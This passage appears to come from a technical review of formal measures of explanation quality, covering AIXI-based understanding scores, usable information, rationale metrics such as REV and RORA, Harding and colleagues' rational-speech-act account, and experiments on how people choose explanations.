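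To measure how well someone uses what they know, Cope and McBurney want tests that require both information about the explanandum and the explainee's background knowledge. They choose the tests using AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter defined as an ideal of rational behaviour. AIXI treats its environment as an unknown program that takes in actions and returns observations and rewards. It starts with every possible program and gives the shorter ones more weight. As *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes, it eliminates programs that conflict with what it has observed. It then takes the action with the highest average future reward across the remaining programs.

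AIXI begins with no knowledge of the world. According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), nobody would want to ride in a car that it was driving, even though no other agent can beat it in one environment without doing worse in another. Its initial ignorance is useful here, because the tester controls what it knows. Cope and McBurney consider how much reward AIXI would collect in a test μ if it first saw the explanandum p, the explainee's background b, both, or neither. The test is fair if

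V(p, b) = V* > 0 and V(p) = V(b) = V(neither) = 0,

where V is AIXI's total reward and V* is the most that any agent could get. The third number, utilisation or Υ, adds up the rewards that the explainee would collect in all the fair tests:

Υ = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V_X(μ)

Here V_X(μ) is the explainee's total reward in test μ, which is at most 1. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each extra bit needed to describe the test, so simpler tests count more. Cope and McBurney adapted this sum from a measure of machine intelligence by Shane Legg and Hutter, which covers all computable environments, not just the fair tests.

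### From understanding to effectiveness

The full measure of understanding, κ, is a product:

κ = κ̂ × c × φ × Υ × I(z; p) / K(p)

The self-report κ̂ is 1 if the explainee claims to understand the explanandum and 0 otherwise. The last factor, I(z; p) / K(p), is the share of the information about p that the explainee has. Explanatory effectiveness is then

ξ = κ(after) − κ(before).

The numbers in the following example are invented. The applicant says both before and after the bank's explanation that she understands the refusal.

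| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report κ̂ | 1 | 1 |
| Compression c | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Integration φ | tanh(0.2) = 0.197 | tanh(0.5) = 0.462 |
| Utilisation Υ | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Share of the information | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Understanding κ | 0.0021 | 0.0222 |

Her understanding grows more than tenfold, but ξ is only about 0.020 because it is a product of several fractions. We can use ξ to rank two explanations for her, but it would be hard to tell whether 0.020 is high.

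Now suppose the explanation makes her realise how complicated the bank's system is, and she says she doesn't understand the refusal after all. Her κ falls to 0 and ξ is −0.002, although every other component has improved.

Cope and McBurney use ξ to define an explanation game, in which an explainer and an explainee interact for a fixed number of steps and both try to maximize ξ. They have different information, since the explainer normally knows more about the explanandum. A developer could use ξ as a reward for training an artificial explainer, or a researcher could use it to assess a past conversation. The score depends on when the game stops, because an explainer may begin well and then confuse the explainee. The definition also assumes that the players cooperate, which Cope and McBurney concede is often false.

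### Does the product measure understanding?

Cope and McBurney argue that someone who meets all four conditions can hardly fail to understand. But multiplying the numbers also requires that someone who completely fails one condition does not understand at all, and they give no argument for this. One clear advantage of the product is that an applicant who feels enlightened but has learned nothing gets a κ of 0, whereas with an average, the feeling alone would raise her score above 0.

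The drawback is that if any factor is 0, the whole product is 0. The fourth housemate, for example, hears about the rain at breakfast and the hole in the roof at lunch. If she can't pass any fair test until she knows about both, Υ is 0 at breakfast and the news about the rain has an effectiveness of 0. So ξ allows for partial understanding only when every factor is above 0.

The self-report seems the worst factor to treat this way, because ratings predicted helpfulness poorly in Hase and Bansal's study. In an explanation game, the explainee can also raise the score by misreporting. If the applicant had said at the start that she did not understand, κ before would have been 0 and ξ would have been 0.022 instead of 0.020. If she already had everything in the "after" column and the bank only persuaded her to say that she understood, ξ would again be 0.022, slightly more than for teaching her.

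Integration can also fall when the applicant learns more. Suppose that after the explanation the relevant part takes up 1,500 bits in her memory, of which 1,000 are specific. The bank then sends her another 1,000 bits of detail about her own case. The ratio falls from 1.5 to 1.25 and φ from 0.46 to 0.24. Even if these details completed her knowledge and raised her share of the information from 0.6 to 1, κ would fall unless compression or utilisation also improved.

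Storing knowledge wastefully can have the opposite effect. Suppose that before the explanation the relevant part takes up 1,200 bits, of which 1,000 are specific, and that its Kolmogorov complexity is 840 bits. These figures give the 0.7 and tanh(0.2) in the table. If she learns nothing and only begins to store the other 200 bits less efficiently, so that they take up 500 bits, c drops to 0.56 while φ rises to 0.46. Their product nearly doubles, and so does κ.

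Which information counts as specific depends on the list of phenomena. If the list contains only the refusal and tomorrow's weather, everything the applicant knows about lending bears on the refusal alone, and φ is 0. If someone adds other banks' decisions to the list, her general knowledge of lending becomes shared, and φ could rise to 0.46 without any change in what she knows. If someone adds the age of her accounts as a separate phenomenon, even the seven-month shortfall bears on two phenomena. She then has no specific information, and the formula for φ divides by zero. The background is also undefined in that case, so there are no fair tests.

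Another problem is that the fair tests depend on the explainee's background knowledge, which an explanation can change, so the applicant may face different tests before and after the explanation. Suppose the bank tells her that lenders prefer long credit histories. This is also relevant to other banks' decisions, so it becomes part of her background knowledge. AIXI could then pass some tests using her background knowledge alone, so those tests would no longer be fair. Her utilisation could therefore go down because she had learned something useful. Using the same tests before and after would at least make the two scores comparable.

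A fair test must also give AIXI no reward unless it has seen both the explanandum and the background. This rules out many tests in which guesses can earn rewards. If the auditor has to predict whether the bank approved each of twenty applicants, he will get some right even if he knows nothing. AIXI would probably do better, because it would learn from the rewards as it went along. So the usual tests of simulatability would not normally be fair.

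The weights are also a problem, because a test that takes 20 bits to describe can add at most 2^(−20), about a millionth, to Υ. To reach the 0.05 in the example, the applicant would need full marks in more than 50,000 such tests. A realistic test about bank lending would take far more than 20 bits to describe.

Cope and McBurney concede that their set of fair tests may include unfair ones and leave out fair ones, and this concession covers the problem of guessing. They don't discuss the tests changing during the explanation, the effect of a single zero, the dependence on the list, or what to do when there is no specific information.

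### Why nobody can calculate it

Even with better definitions, nobody could calculate κ exactly, because no program can compute K(x) for every x. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives a short proof. If such a program existed, someone could use it to write a second program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one with a complexity above a million bits. The second program's instructions have a fixed length, say 10,000 bits, and specifying the number one million takes about 40 more. A program of about 10,040 bits would then print a string that supposedly needs more than a million bits, which is a contradiction.

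The length of any program that prints x is still an upper bound on K(x), so an ordinary file compressor gives a rough estimate. But nobody can generally show that the estimate is close. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) cites Gregory Chaitin's theorem that every formal system has a limit such that it cannot prove any particular string's complexity exceeds it, even though nearly all strings' complexities do. On typical machines the limit is often no more than a few thousand bits. If a researcher replaced K with the length of a compressor's output, the estimate of c could only be too high, but the estimate of I(z; p), which is a difference between two complexities, could be wrong in either direction.

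K(x) also depends on the choice of universal computer. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that changing the computer changes K(x) only by a constant, but that AIXI has no such guarantee. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proves that a different choice can bring AIXI arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, and any computable agent arbitrarily close to the highest. Υ uses the same kind of weights, so it probably has the same weakness. Two researchers who chose different universal computers could then disagree about which of two applicants understands her refusal better.

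AIXI cannot be computed either, because it has to consider every possible program. Cope and McBurney acknowledge this problem with both K and AIXI and call for substitutes.

### Information that a limited reasoner can use

For most people, "8,633 is 89 × 97" is a good explanation of why 8,633 isn't prime. But anyone who has the number could in principle have worked out the factors, so the explanation adds no information under Claude Shannon's standard, probability-based theory. A theorem of that theory, the data processing inequality, states that no computation on some data can increase the information the data holds about anything else.

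Kolmogorov complexity behaves in much the same way. If a short program can compute a message from what the explainee already holds, receiving the message barely changes I(z; p), so any substantial gain in ξ must come from the other factors. Guo and colleagues' proof about ideally rational agents depends on the same fact.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, changed the definition of information to take account of who receives it. They start with a set V of predictors, which are the ways of turning data into a prediction that are open to a particular reasoner. A predictor f sees data x and gives the true answer y a probability f[x](y). The cost of that prediction is −log₂ f[x](y), so giving the truth a probability of 100% costs nothing, 50% costs one bit and 25% costs two. The reasoner's uncertainty is the lowest average cost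 that any predictor in V can achieve, and usable information is the amount by which the data reduces it:

H_V(Y | X) = lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y) over all f in V

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y) is the same quantity for predictors that see no data. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals Shannon information. With a smaller set, the data processing inequality no longer holds. Xu and colleagues give the example of a message encrypted with a public key. The encrypted and plain versions hold the same Shannon information, because a reader with unlimited computing power could recover the original. But a reader who can't break the code gets almost no usable information from the encrypted version and a lot from the plain one, so decrypting the message creates usable information.

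For an explanation R that comes with data X, the relevant quantity is what R adds:

I_V(R → Y | X) = H_V(Y | X) − H_V(Y | X, R)

Suppose the bank gives every refused applicant its whole scoring formula, followed by one sentence that names her obstacle, which is card debt for 50% of them, a late payment for 30% and recently opened accounts for 20%. An applicant with unlimited computing power could find her obstacle by putting her own details into the formula, so the sentence adds 0 bits. Applicants who can't use the formula can do no better than assign those probabilities to the three obstacles, which gives an average log loss of 1.49 bits. The sentence reduces that loss to 0, so it gives them 1.49 bits of usable information.

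The measure also has a version for single cases, which *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls pointwise. The true obstacle for this applicant is the age of her accounts, and the sentence raises its probability from 20% to 100%, a gain of 2.32 bits. The earlier message about card debt, which doubled that probability but led her to contest a late payment, would count as a gain of one bit. A score based on the explainee's decisions, like Harding and colleagues', would treat that message differently. The pointwise gain is negative when the data leads a predictor to give the truth a lower probability than before.

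Usable information accounts for the fact that a redundant message can help, but not for how it helps. Guo and colleagues describe two ways. A misinformed agent, in their terms, in effect sees a blurred version of the data, and an explanation helps if it is easier to use than the data. A misoptimising agent has accurate beliefs but chooses badly, and an explanation can help it judge whether to trust the system's prediction. Guo and colleagues also argue that an agent with no idea how the data or the predictions relate to the truth can't benefit in either way, because it has no grounds for assessing the explanation. To help such an agent, the explanation would have to give it the missing information directly.

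Usable information would be a good substitute for part of κ. It could replace the share of information about the explanandum, and perhaps some of utilisation, since it counts only what the explainee can turn into predictions. It could not replace compression, integration or the self-report. Xu and colleagues prove that researchers can estimate usable information from examples, as long as V is not too complex. The estimation error typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes four times as many.

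The result depends on the choice of V. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) gives the example of a V that contains only linear predictors, in which case the result measures only linearly usable information. For a neural network, V can be everything the network could learn to compute. To choose V for the applicant, someone would need to know which predictions she can make, and she may be able to make some they didn't expect.

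### Scoring written explanations in bits

Researchers have applied usable information mainly to rationales, which are short written justifications of an answer. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, wanted to measure how much a rationale adds to the question and the answer. For the question of where to keep mushrooms fresh, "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator" is a vacuous rationale, because it only joins the two. They train one language model, g′, to give the answer from the vacuous rationale b, and another, g, to give it from b and the real rationale r. Their score is the pointwise gain:

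REV = log g[r, b](y) − log g′[b](y)

The two language models are student models, since they take the explainee's place. On a set of commonsense questions, vacuous rationales got high scores on earlier accuracy-based measures but low scores on REV. REV can still be positive for a rationale that supports a wrong answer, because it measures how much new support the rationale gives to an answer, not whether the answer is correct.

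In *RORA*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested four kinds of rationale on yes-or-no questions and found that rationales could get a high REV score by giving away the answer, a problem called leakage. Their score, RORA, estimates the usable information in a rationale without its leaked parts. A small model first finds the words that give away the answer. Another model then rewrites those words to fit each possible answer, and the evaluating model learns to ignore whatever changes between the versions.

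| Rationale | REV | RORA |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts ("People can ride horses") | −0.038 | 0.115 |
| The same facts, then "The answer is True" | 0.145 | 0.119 |
| The question and answer as one sentence | −0.005 | 0.043 |
| "The answer is True" alone | 0.147 | 0.038 |

The two scores have different scales, so only the order within each column matters. REV ranked the statement of the answer highest and the relevant facts lowest. RORA scored both rationales that included facts well above the other two. It also ranked rationales from four language models in the same order as human raters did, while REV gave its two lowest scores to the two models that people rated highest. Jiang and colleagues attribute the problem to the fact that such scores measure how easily a model can use the information in a rationale, and "The answer is True" is very easy to use even though it explains nothing.

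Later estimates suggest that many rationales add little. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) reports the usable information in rationales for seven datasets. Five of the values lie between −0.0013 and 0.0044. The other two are 0.178, for school mathematics problems, where one would expect intermediate steps to help, and −0.222, for judging whether film reviews are positive. Xu and colleagues prove that usable information can't be negative if the reasoner can ignore the data. The negative value for film reviews therefore presumably means that the trained model fell short of the best predictor in its set, and the other estimates may contain similar errors.

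Using the best predictor causes another difficulty, because Chen and colleagues' model g learns from many rationales and their answers before it scores new ones. Its scores reflect what an explainee could get from such rationales after much practice, but the applicant reads only one letter from the bank. *Chart-RVR* (2025), a study of questions about charts, avoids this training by using a large existing model as a fixed evaluator. A rationale's score is how much it raises the log-probability that the evaluator gives to the right answer. Step-by-step rationales from a model without special training for the task lowered this log-probability, even though the study scored only rationales that had led to correct answers. A fixed evaluator is closer to a particular explainee, but the score depends on that one model's quirks.

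Finzi and colleagues' *From Entropy to Epiplexity* deals with a different part of understanding, which is finding a pattern. They look for the program P that describes a dataset most briefly within a time limit T, counting both the length of the program and the average number of bits the data still needs once one has it:

P* = the program that minimises |P| + average of log₂ 1/P(X)

The length of P* is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure that an observer with limited time can learn from it. The remaining bits are what still looks random to that observer. In one experiment, language models were trained to predict how rows of black and white cells change under three simple rules. One rule gave repetitive patterns that the models learned almost at once, so the data had little structure and little randomness. Another gave results the models could not learn to predict at all. The third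 gave results that the models kept getting better at predicting as training continued, and these results had high epiplexity. All three rules are about equally short, so Kolmogorov complexity would hardly distinguish them.

Epiplexity is close to the idea that understanding means having a concise and accurate description. In practice, the area between a model's training curve and its final error gives a rough estimate of it. But epiplexity describes what a model learns from a whole dataset, and Finzi and colleagues stress that it does not depend on whether the structure matters for any particular task. Another bank's lending records could have high epiplexity and still not explain why this bank refused the applicant.

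## Can an explanation be scored by the decisions it improves?

The message about card debt gave the refused loan applicant one bit of usable information, but the bank refused her again. If we score messages by how much they improve the outcome of her decision, this one gets 0 and "your accounts are too young" gets 100.

Harding and colleagues build a full account of explanation on this idea. In their account, a remark must cite a cause to count as an explanation, and the explainee's payoffs determine how good the explanation is.

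Harding and colleagues use this division to answer van Fraassen, who discussed a death in a carriage accident. A physician attributes the death to multiple haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to a faulty brake, and a civic planner to tall shrubbery at the turning. Van Fraassen concluded that the relation between an explanation and a fact varies with context. Critics replied that if nothing limits this relation, anything can explain anything. Harding and colleagues think that all four people cite parts of the same causal model, and that the most useful part depends on what the audience has to decide. A jury has to decide whether to convict the driver, so it needs to hear about his negligence. If the physician saw the crash and testified about whether the driver was distracted, she would be wrong to talk about internal injuries.

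### Reasoning about what the other person will infer

The account extends the rational speech act model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012 as a mathematical version of Grice's ideas about conversation. The sentence "I ate some of the biscuits" is true even if the speaker ate them all, but we infer that she left a few because otherwise she would have said "all". The model reproduces such inferences using a listener who takes words literally, a speaker who chooses her words with that listener in mind, and a second listener who interprets them with that speaker in mind.

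Harding and colleagues call the explainer the "speaker" and the explainee the "listener". Write s for a causal situation, which is a causal model together with the values of its variables, and P(s) for the explainee's prior belief in it. The literal explainee updates on a message m by elimination, as the loan applicant did, which gives him the beliefs P₀(s | m). He then chooses an action a with probability

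π₀(a | m) ∝ exp(β × Σ P₀(s | m) × u(a, s)),

where ∝ means "is proportional to", the sum runs over all situations, and u(a, s) is the payoff of the action in situation s. The number β measures his rationality. At 0 he acts at random, and as β grows he becomes more and more likely to take the action with the highest expected payoff.

The explainer knows the true situation. For each message, she works out the payoff that the literal explainee would get:

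U(m, s) = Σ π₀(a | m) × u(a, s)

This sum runs over his actions. She subtracts the message's cost, which covers the effort of producing and understanding it, and chooses a message with probability

P_E(m | s) ∝ exp(β_E × [U(m, s) − cost(m)]),

where β_E is her own rationality. The pragmatic explainee considers how likely she would have been to choose this message in each situation:

P₁(s | m) ∝ P(s) × P_E(m | s)

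He acts on these beliefs by the same rule as before, which gives the probabilities π₁(a | m). The goodness of the explanation is his expected payoff with it minus his expected payoff without it:

Goodness(m, s) = Σ π₁(a | m) × u(a, s) − Σ π(a) × u(a, s)

Here π(a) is the probability that he would take action a if he had only his prior beliefs. Both sums use the payoffs in the true situation, so merely raising false hopes does not increase an explanation's score. A negative score means that giving no explanation would have been better.

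These formulas allow the explainer to say something false. In Harding and colleagues' examples, false messages score lower because they lead the explainee to worse actions. Harding and colleagues also assume that the explainer knows the whole truth and wants only to help, but they say future work could drop both assumptions.

### The thatched roof

In Harding and colleagues' main example, a thatched house burns down during a drought. Bob lives nearby and knows about the thatch and the drought, but not whether either can cause a fire. He asks Alice why the house burned. His own roof is thatched too, and he is wondering whether to replace it. He considers four causal structures equally likely, and his payoffs depend on which is true. The payoffs are the same in the conference paper and the extended version.

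| | Fires need only thatch | Fires need only drought | Fires need both | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the roof | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep the roof | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

Suppose fires in fact need both. "Because of the roof" rules out only the structure in which thatch plays no part, and "because of the drought" rules out only the one in which drought plays no part. Each answer leaves Bob with three equally likely structures, so the two are equally informative. But the first is more useful to him, because his decision depends only on whether thatch causes fires.

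After hearing "because of the roof", a literal Bob with a rationality of 1 expects a payoff of −1 from keeping it and 0 from replacing it. He keeps it with probability exp(−1) / (exp(−1) + exp(0)), which is 27%, so his expected payoff is −0.27. The full score uses the pragmatic Bob. The table's figures for him hold if Alice always picks the more useful of the two answers and both take the same effort to give.

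| Alice's answer | Literal Bob's payoff | Pragmatic Bob's payoff | Goodness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Because of the roof" | −0.27 | −0.27 | 0.11 |
| No answer | −0.38 | −0.38 | 0 |
| "Because of the drought" | −0.42 | −0.73 | −0.35 |

Alice's remark about the drought is true and cites a real cause, yet it is worse than saying nothing. It is worst for the pragmatic Bob, who reasons that she would have mentioned the roof if thatch had played any part. He concludes that his roof is safe and keeps it 73% of the time.

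The example is flawed because a Bob who maximises his expected payoff perfectly, as Harding and colleagues mostly assume people do, would replace his roof even if Alice said nothing. They write that hearing about the roof allows Bob to make the sensible decision to replace his own, but keeping it already has an expected payoff of −0.5 before she speaks. For the literal Bob, that payoff stays below zero after either answer. He gets 0 with either answer or with none, so neither improves his decision.

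The example works with different payoffs. If keeping a harmless thatched roof were worth 4 instead of 1, a maximising Bob would keep his roof by default and replace it only after hearing "because of the roof". That answer would then score 1 and the answer about the drought 0. The roof is the better cause to mention in both cases, but its score rises from 0 to 1 because of one payoff that Alice's explanation did not affect. To score a real explanation this way, a researcher would need to know the explainee's payoffs and how reliably he acts on them.

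### When the explainer doesn't know what the explainee wants

Alice often won't know why Bob is asking. If she can list the decisions he might face, she can weight the payoffs in each by how likely he is to face it. Suppose he may instead be thinking of moving to an area without droughts, which is worth doing only if droughts cause fires. If both decisions are equally likely, the roof and the drought are equally good causes to mention. But if Bob already knows that drought was a cause, only the roof can still improve his decisions. In this way, Harding and colleagues get a preference for unknown causes without making novelty a condition, as Halpern and Pearl did. (With these payoffs, the result again needs a Bob who sometimes errs, since a maximising one would already both move and replace his roof.)

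When Alice can't list his decisions at all, Harding and colleagues substitute a manipulation game. The explainee picks one variable to change and scores a point if changing it would change whether the fact holds. The game tests his choice in every possible context c, meaning every way the background conditions could have been, and weights each by its probability:

u(X, s) = Σ P(c) × M(X, c)

M(X, c) is 1 if some change to the variable X would change the fact in context c, given the causal structure in s, and 0 otherwise. Suppose that 10% of houses have thatched roofs and there is a drought 60% of the time.

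| Bob changes | Fires need only thatch | Fires need only drought | Fires need both | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The roof | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| The drought | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

If fires need both, changing the roof helps whenever there is a drought, but ending the drought helps only if the roof is thatched. Alice should therefore mention the roof, which is the less common condition. If either is enough, ending the drought helps whenever the roof isn't thatched, so she should mention the drought. Psychologists had already found that people tend to cite the abnormal cause when an outcome needs several causes, and the normal one when a single cause is enough. If Alice mentions the roof, the pragmatic Bob can infer that fires are more likely to need both conditions than just one.

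When fires need both, a maximising Bob with no explanation would pick a variable at random and expect 0.35. Mentioning the roof raises this to 0.6, so the explanation has a goodness of 0.25. The manipulation game therefore avoids the flaw in the first version of the example, but it assumes that everyone who asks "why" wants to control the outcome.

A preference for short explanations comes from the cost of messages. Bob knows that Charlie, Dana or both drank his milk, and he wants to confront whoever did. In fact, both did. If Alice names both, Bob is guaranteed a payoff of 1. If she names only Charlie, the literal Bob can't tell whether Dana drank some too, and if he breaks the tie at random he expects 0.5. Alice should name both unless the longer answer costs her at least 0.5 more. If Dana usually drinks his milk, Bob will suspect her anyway, and he learns nearly everything he needs from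 hearing Charlie's name. The cost affects which message Alice chooses, but the goodness formula does not subtract it, so a rambling explanation can score as well as a short one if it leads to the same decision.

Wording also affects how much effort an explanation takes to understand. "The short circuit caused the fire" and "the most noteworthy event of the year caused the fire" may describe the same event, but most people would need more effort to work out what the second refers to. Someone who has heard about the event but doesn't know the term "short circuit" might find the second easier.

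The right level of detail follows from what the pragmatic explainee infers. A pigeon trained to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet target. Bob asks why, because he wants to buy every kind of target the pigeon will peck and no others. His options are scarlet, crimson and blue, and he knows that scarlet works. If Alice says "because it's red", he buys scarlet and crimson, which is right. If she says "because it's scarlet", he infers that only scarlet works, since she would otherwise have named a broader category. If the right purchase scores 1 and any other scores 0, "red" has a goodness of 0.75 and "scarlet" has a goodness of −0.25, even though the pigeon did peck because the target was scarlet.

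Harding and colleagues name several kinds of explanation that the account does not yet cover:

- In scientific inquiry, people often ask why without ever facing a concrete decision. Harding and colleagues suggest treating a scientific community as the explainee, but someone would have to specify its knowledge and aims.
- People also explain things to themselves. Harding and colleagues propose that someone who seeks an explanation alone is trying to become able to answer a hypothetical explainee's question, but they have not shown how this helps people to learn or generalise.
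- Some explanations introduce a variable that the explainee had never thought of. The model can't represent this, because every situation he considers possible contains the same variables. Bob can be unsure whether thatch causes fires, but not discover that there is such a thing as an electrical fault.

### How people choose explanations

Several experiments have tested whether people choose explanations in roughly this way. *Do as I explain* (Kirfel, Harding and colleagues, 2024) had 590 people play a game show with a teammate. A blue switch came on 80% of the time and an orange one 20%. Depending on the condition, the team either won or lost a point, and this happened either when both switches came on or when at least one did. Both came on in the first round. The teammate didn't know these probabilities but could influence one switch in the next round. When the teammate asked why they had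 won or lost the point, participants could cite the blue switch, cite the orange one, or call the two explanations equally good.

There were three kinds of button. One turned the switch on or off for certain, another changed its probability of coming on by 20 percentage points, and the third set that probability to 90% or 10%. With two outcomes and two causal structures, this made twelve conditions. The design separates useful causes from abnormal ones. Suppose the team loses a point if both switches come on. A button that lowers a probability by 20 points works best on the rarer orange switch, where it gives a 100% chance of avoiding the loss, compared with 88% on the blue one. A button that sets the probability to 10% works best on the blue switch, with a 98% chance compared with 92%. The switches and rules are the same in both cases, so someone who prefers to cite abnormal causes would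 give the same answer each time.

Kirfel and colleagues conclude that people like to give explanations that point to the best intervention. They assume that explainers balance relevance to the teammate's next move against accuracy, and they count "equally good" as the accurate answer because both switches were causes. A model based on relevance alone correlated moderately better with participants' choices (0.61) than one based on accuracy alone (0.47). However, participants had just answered which switch they would influence themselves, which may have prompted them to think about intervening.

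*Cooperative Explanation as Rational Communication* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an explainer who cares about the explainee's confusion rather than his payoffs. In its example, Alice is leading Bob to a convenience store by an odd route, and he asks why. The main street may be closed for a parade, Alice may need cash, one store may be shut, and the bank workers may be on strike. A hundred people each saw nine rounds drawn from fifteen scenarios and ticked the facts they thought Alice should mention.

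In the model, Alice values a message by how likely it makes her present and future steps seem to Bob. With t for the current step, the value is

V(m) = Σ γ^k × P(step t + k | Bob's beliefs after m),

averaged over what Bob might believe. The number γ, which is less than 1, gives later steps less weight. Alice subtracts a cost for each fact she mentions and a separate "social cost" for each one that Bob already knows, since telling people what they know can seem condescending. Chandra and colleagues fitted the full model and four reduced or altered versions to participants' answers. In the table, r² is the share of the variation in those answers that each version accounts for.

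| Version of the model | r² |
|---|---|
| Full model | 0.88 |
| Alice assumes that Bob knows of nothing unusual | 0.86 |
| Alice ignores his future confusion | 0.81 |
| No social cost, but one more layer of reasoning about the other person | 0.73 |
| No social cost | 0.51 |

Participants almost never mentioned redundant facts, and the model could reproduce this only when it included the social cost. Participants also thought ahead. In one scenario, Bob asked about a detour to the cash machine, but many participants also mentioned the parade because it would affect the way back.

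Other people's feelings can matter too. In *Empathy in Explanation* (Collins, Chandra and colleagues, 2025), participants played a doctor whose patient asks what caused a fatal disease. The cause was a virus, heavy drinking in college, or both. Some patients were at ease with their past, while others often wondered whether drinking had been their greatest mistake. The researchers recruited 125 people, 25 of whom failed a quiz about the disease.

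Afterwards, 49% of participants said they had taken the patient's temperament into account (the "tactful" group) and 51% said they had not (the "candid" group). The tactful group mentioned both the virus result and whether the patient had drunk too much 56.6% of the time, and the candid group did so 84.3% of the time. Collins and colleagues modelled the doctor as valuing the patient's understanding and subtracting a penalty for regret, which depended on the probability the patient would assign to becoming ill even without drinking. Removing the penalty lowered r² from 0.84 to 0.58 for the tactful group and left it at 0.96 for the candid group. Some difference was to be expected, because participants were grouped by their own accounts of what they had done. When Collins and colleagues repeated the experiment with 120 new participants and milk in place of alcohol, the regret penalty hardly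 improved the fit for the tactful group (r² was 0.76 with it and 0.70 without). Participants may have expected patients to feel less regret about drinking milk.

The dying patient is also an awkward case for Harding and colleagues. Collins and colleagues told participants that the patient had only days to live and had given up alcohol long ago, so that no explanation could change what the patient did. If only practical decisions counted, every explanation would score 0. Yet the candid participants usually gave both facts, and Collins and colleagues' model fitted much worse if the doctor in it didn't care whether the patient drew the right conclusions about the causes. Harding and colleagues could treat the patient as playing a manipulation game, but the patient will never have a chance to manipulate anything.

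All three experiments tested what explainers choose to say, but none measured whether the explainee then made better decisions, which is what the goodness score is about.

### Measuring the value of AI explanations

Guo and colleagues compare people's decisions with and without explanations. They average over many cases, such as all the patients for whom an AI system predicts a disease, whereas Harding and colleagues score one message for one explainee. Guo and colleagues also ask how much an explanation could have helped, so that a researcher can tell a bad explanation from a task that leaves no room for improvement.

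Let R(V) be the expected payoff of an ideal agent who sees information V and knows how it relates to the truth. R(nothing) is then the best expected payoff from treating every case alike. X is the full data on a case, and A is the decision people make without an explanation.

| Value | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic | R(X) − R(nothing) | How much anyone could gain by using the data perfectly |
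| Human-complementary | R(X) − R(A) | How much of that gain people's own decisions do not already capture |
| Behavioural | average payoff with the explanation − average payoff without it | How much the explanation changes what people achieve |

The theoretic value is the same for every explanation of the same cases, because an ideal agent who has the data needs no explanation. Guo and colleagues see this as an advantage because researchers can check whether a task is worth studying before they design an explanation for it. To compare explanations, Guo and colleagues calculate what an ideal agent could achieve with each explanation alone.

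In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy is worth 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and doing nothing is worth 0.5. In a set of chest X-rays and patient records, the theoretic value was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of what a doctor could get by making the same choice for every patient. They then compared four explanations of a model's predictions. Showing a similar earlier patient conveyed more by itself than LIME or SHAP, two methods that score how much each feature influenced a prediction. But all four conveyed far less than 0.12, so a doctor would still have to get most of the relevant information from the patient's own data. The example illustrates the calculation but isn't evidence of how doctors behave, because the doctors' decisions came from a set of rules applied to radiology reports.

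Guo and colleagues reanalysed two earlier experiments with human participants. In one, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They judged poorly without help, and an ideal agent who saw only those judgments could have achieved about a fifth of the possible gain.

| Explanation | Gain in accuracy, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap of the words that influenced the AI | 10 | 7 to 13 |
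| Two similar reviews | 8 | 4 to 11 |
| Heatmap of random words | 7 | 3 to 10 |

In the other experiment, participants judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive. Explanations changed their accuracy by between −2 and 1 points. Guo and colleagues found that most of these explanations added almost no information beyond what participants' own decisions already reflected, and say that their method would have predicted the result. They also cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, about half of which provided explanations. It found that the explanations did not significantly improve decision quality.

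An explanation can also contain information that its recipient fails to use. Guo and colleagues simulated an audit in which the auditor had to tell whether a model's training data had included toxic comments. The explanations listed the model's most important internal features. Three features gave an ideal agent nearly all the information it could use. But compared with having no features, a language model playing the auditor was only 2 points more accurate with three features and 4 points more accurate with five.

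A large behavioural gain can also be misleading. It can exceed the theoretic value if people without the explanation do worse than someone who gives the same answer in every case. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that the task was badly designed, because just telling people how common each outcome is could have helped them.

All these values depend on the payoffs. If missing a disease is far worse than doing an unnecessary biopsy, an explanation that helps doctors rule out the disease may be worth less than one that helps them find it. When the payoffs are unclear, Guo and colleagues suggest calculating the value under a range of payoffs and taking the worst case. If one explanation is worth more to an ideal agent under every possible set of payoffs, the choice of payoffs doesn't affect the ranking. But if it is worth more under some payoffs and less under others, someone has to decide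 whose payoffs to use.

### Better decisions without understanding

Instead of explaining the fire, Alice could just tell Bob to replace his roof. Suppose she would say this exactly when keeping it is a mistake. Her advice then lets Bob rule out only the possibility that fires need nothing but drought, as does "because of the roof". If he reasons from the advice, he ends up with the same beliefs and expected payoff as he would from the explanation. If he simply obeys, his payoff is 0, which is better than the average of −0.27 for the Bob with a rationality of 1 who hears the explanation. The advice would then score 0.38 and the explanation 0.11.

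Harding and colleagues deny that an explanation is a disguised recommendation, because it works by changing what Bob believes about causes. They support this with a variant in which Alice doesn't know whether Bob wants to prevent a fire or wants his house to burn down so that he can claim the insurance. If he wants the insurance, he should keep the thatch. The explanation "Because of the roof" helps him with either goal. The recommendation "Replace your roof" lowers his payoff by 1 if he follows it and wants the insurance. If both goals are equally likely, following it gives him an average payoff of −0.5, which is worse than the −0.27 he would expect after the explanation.

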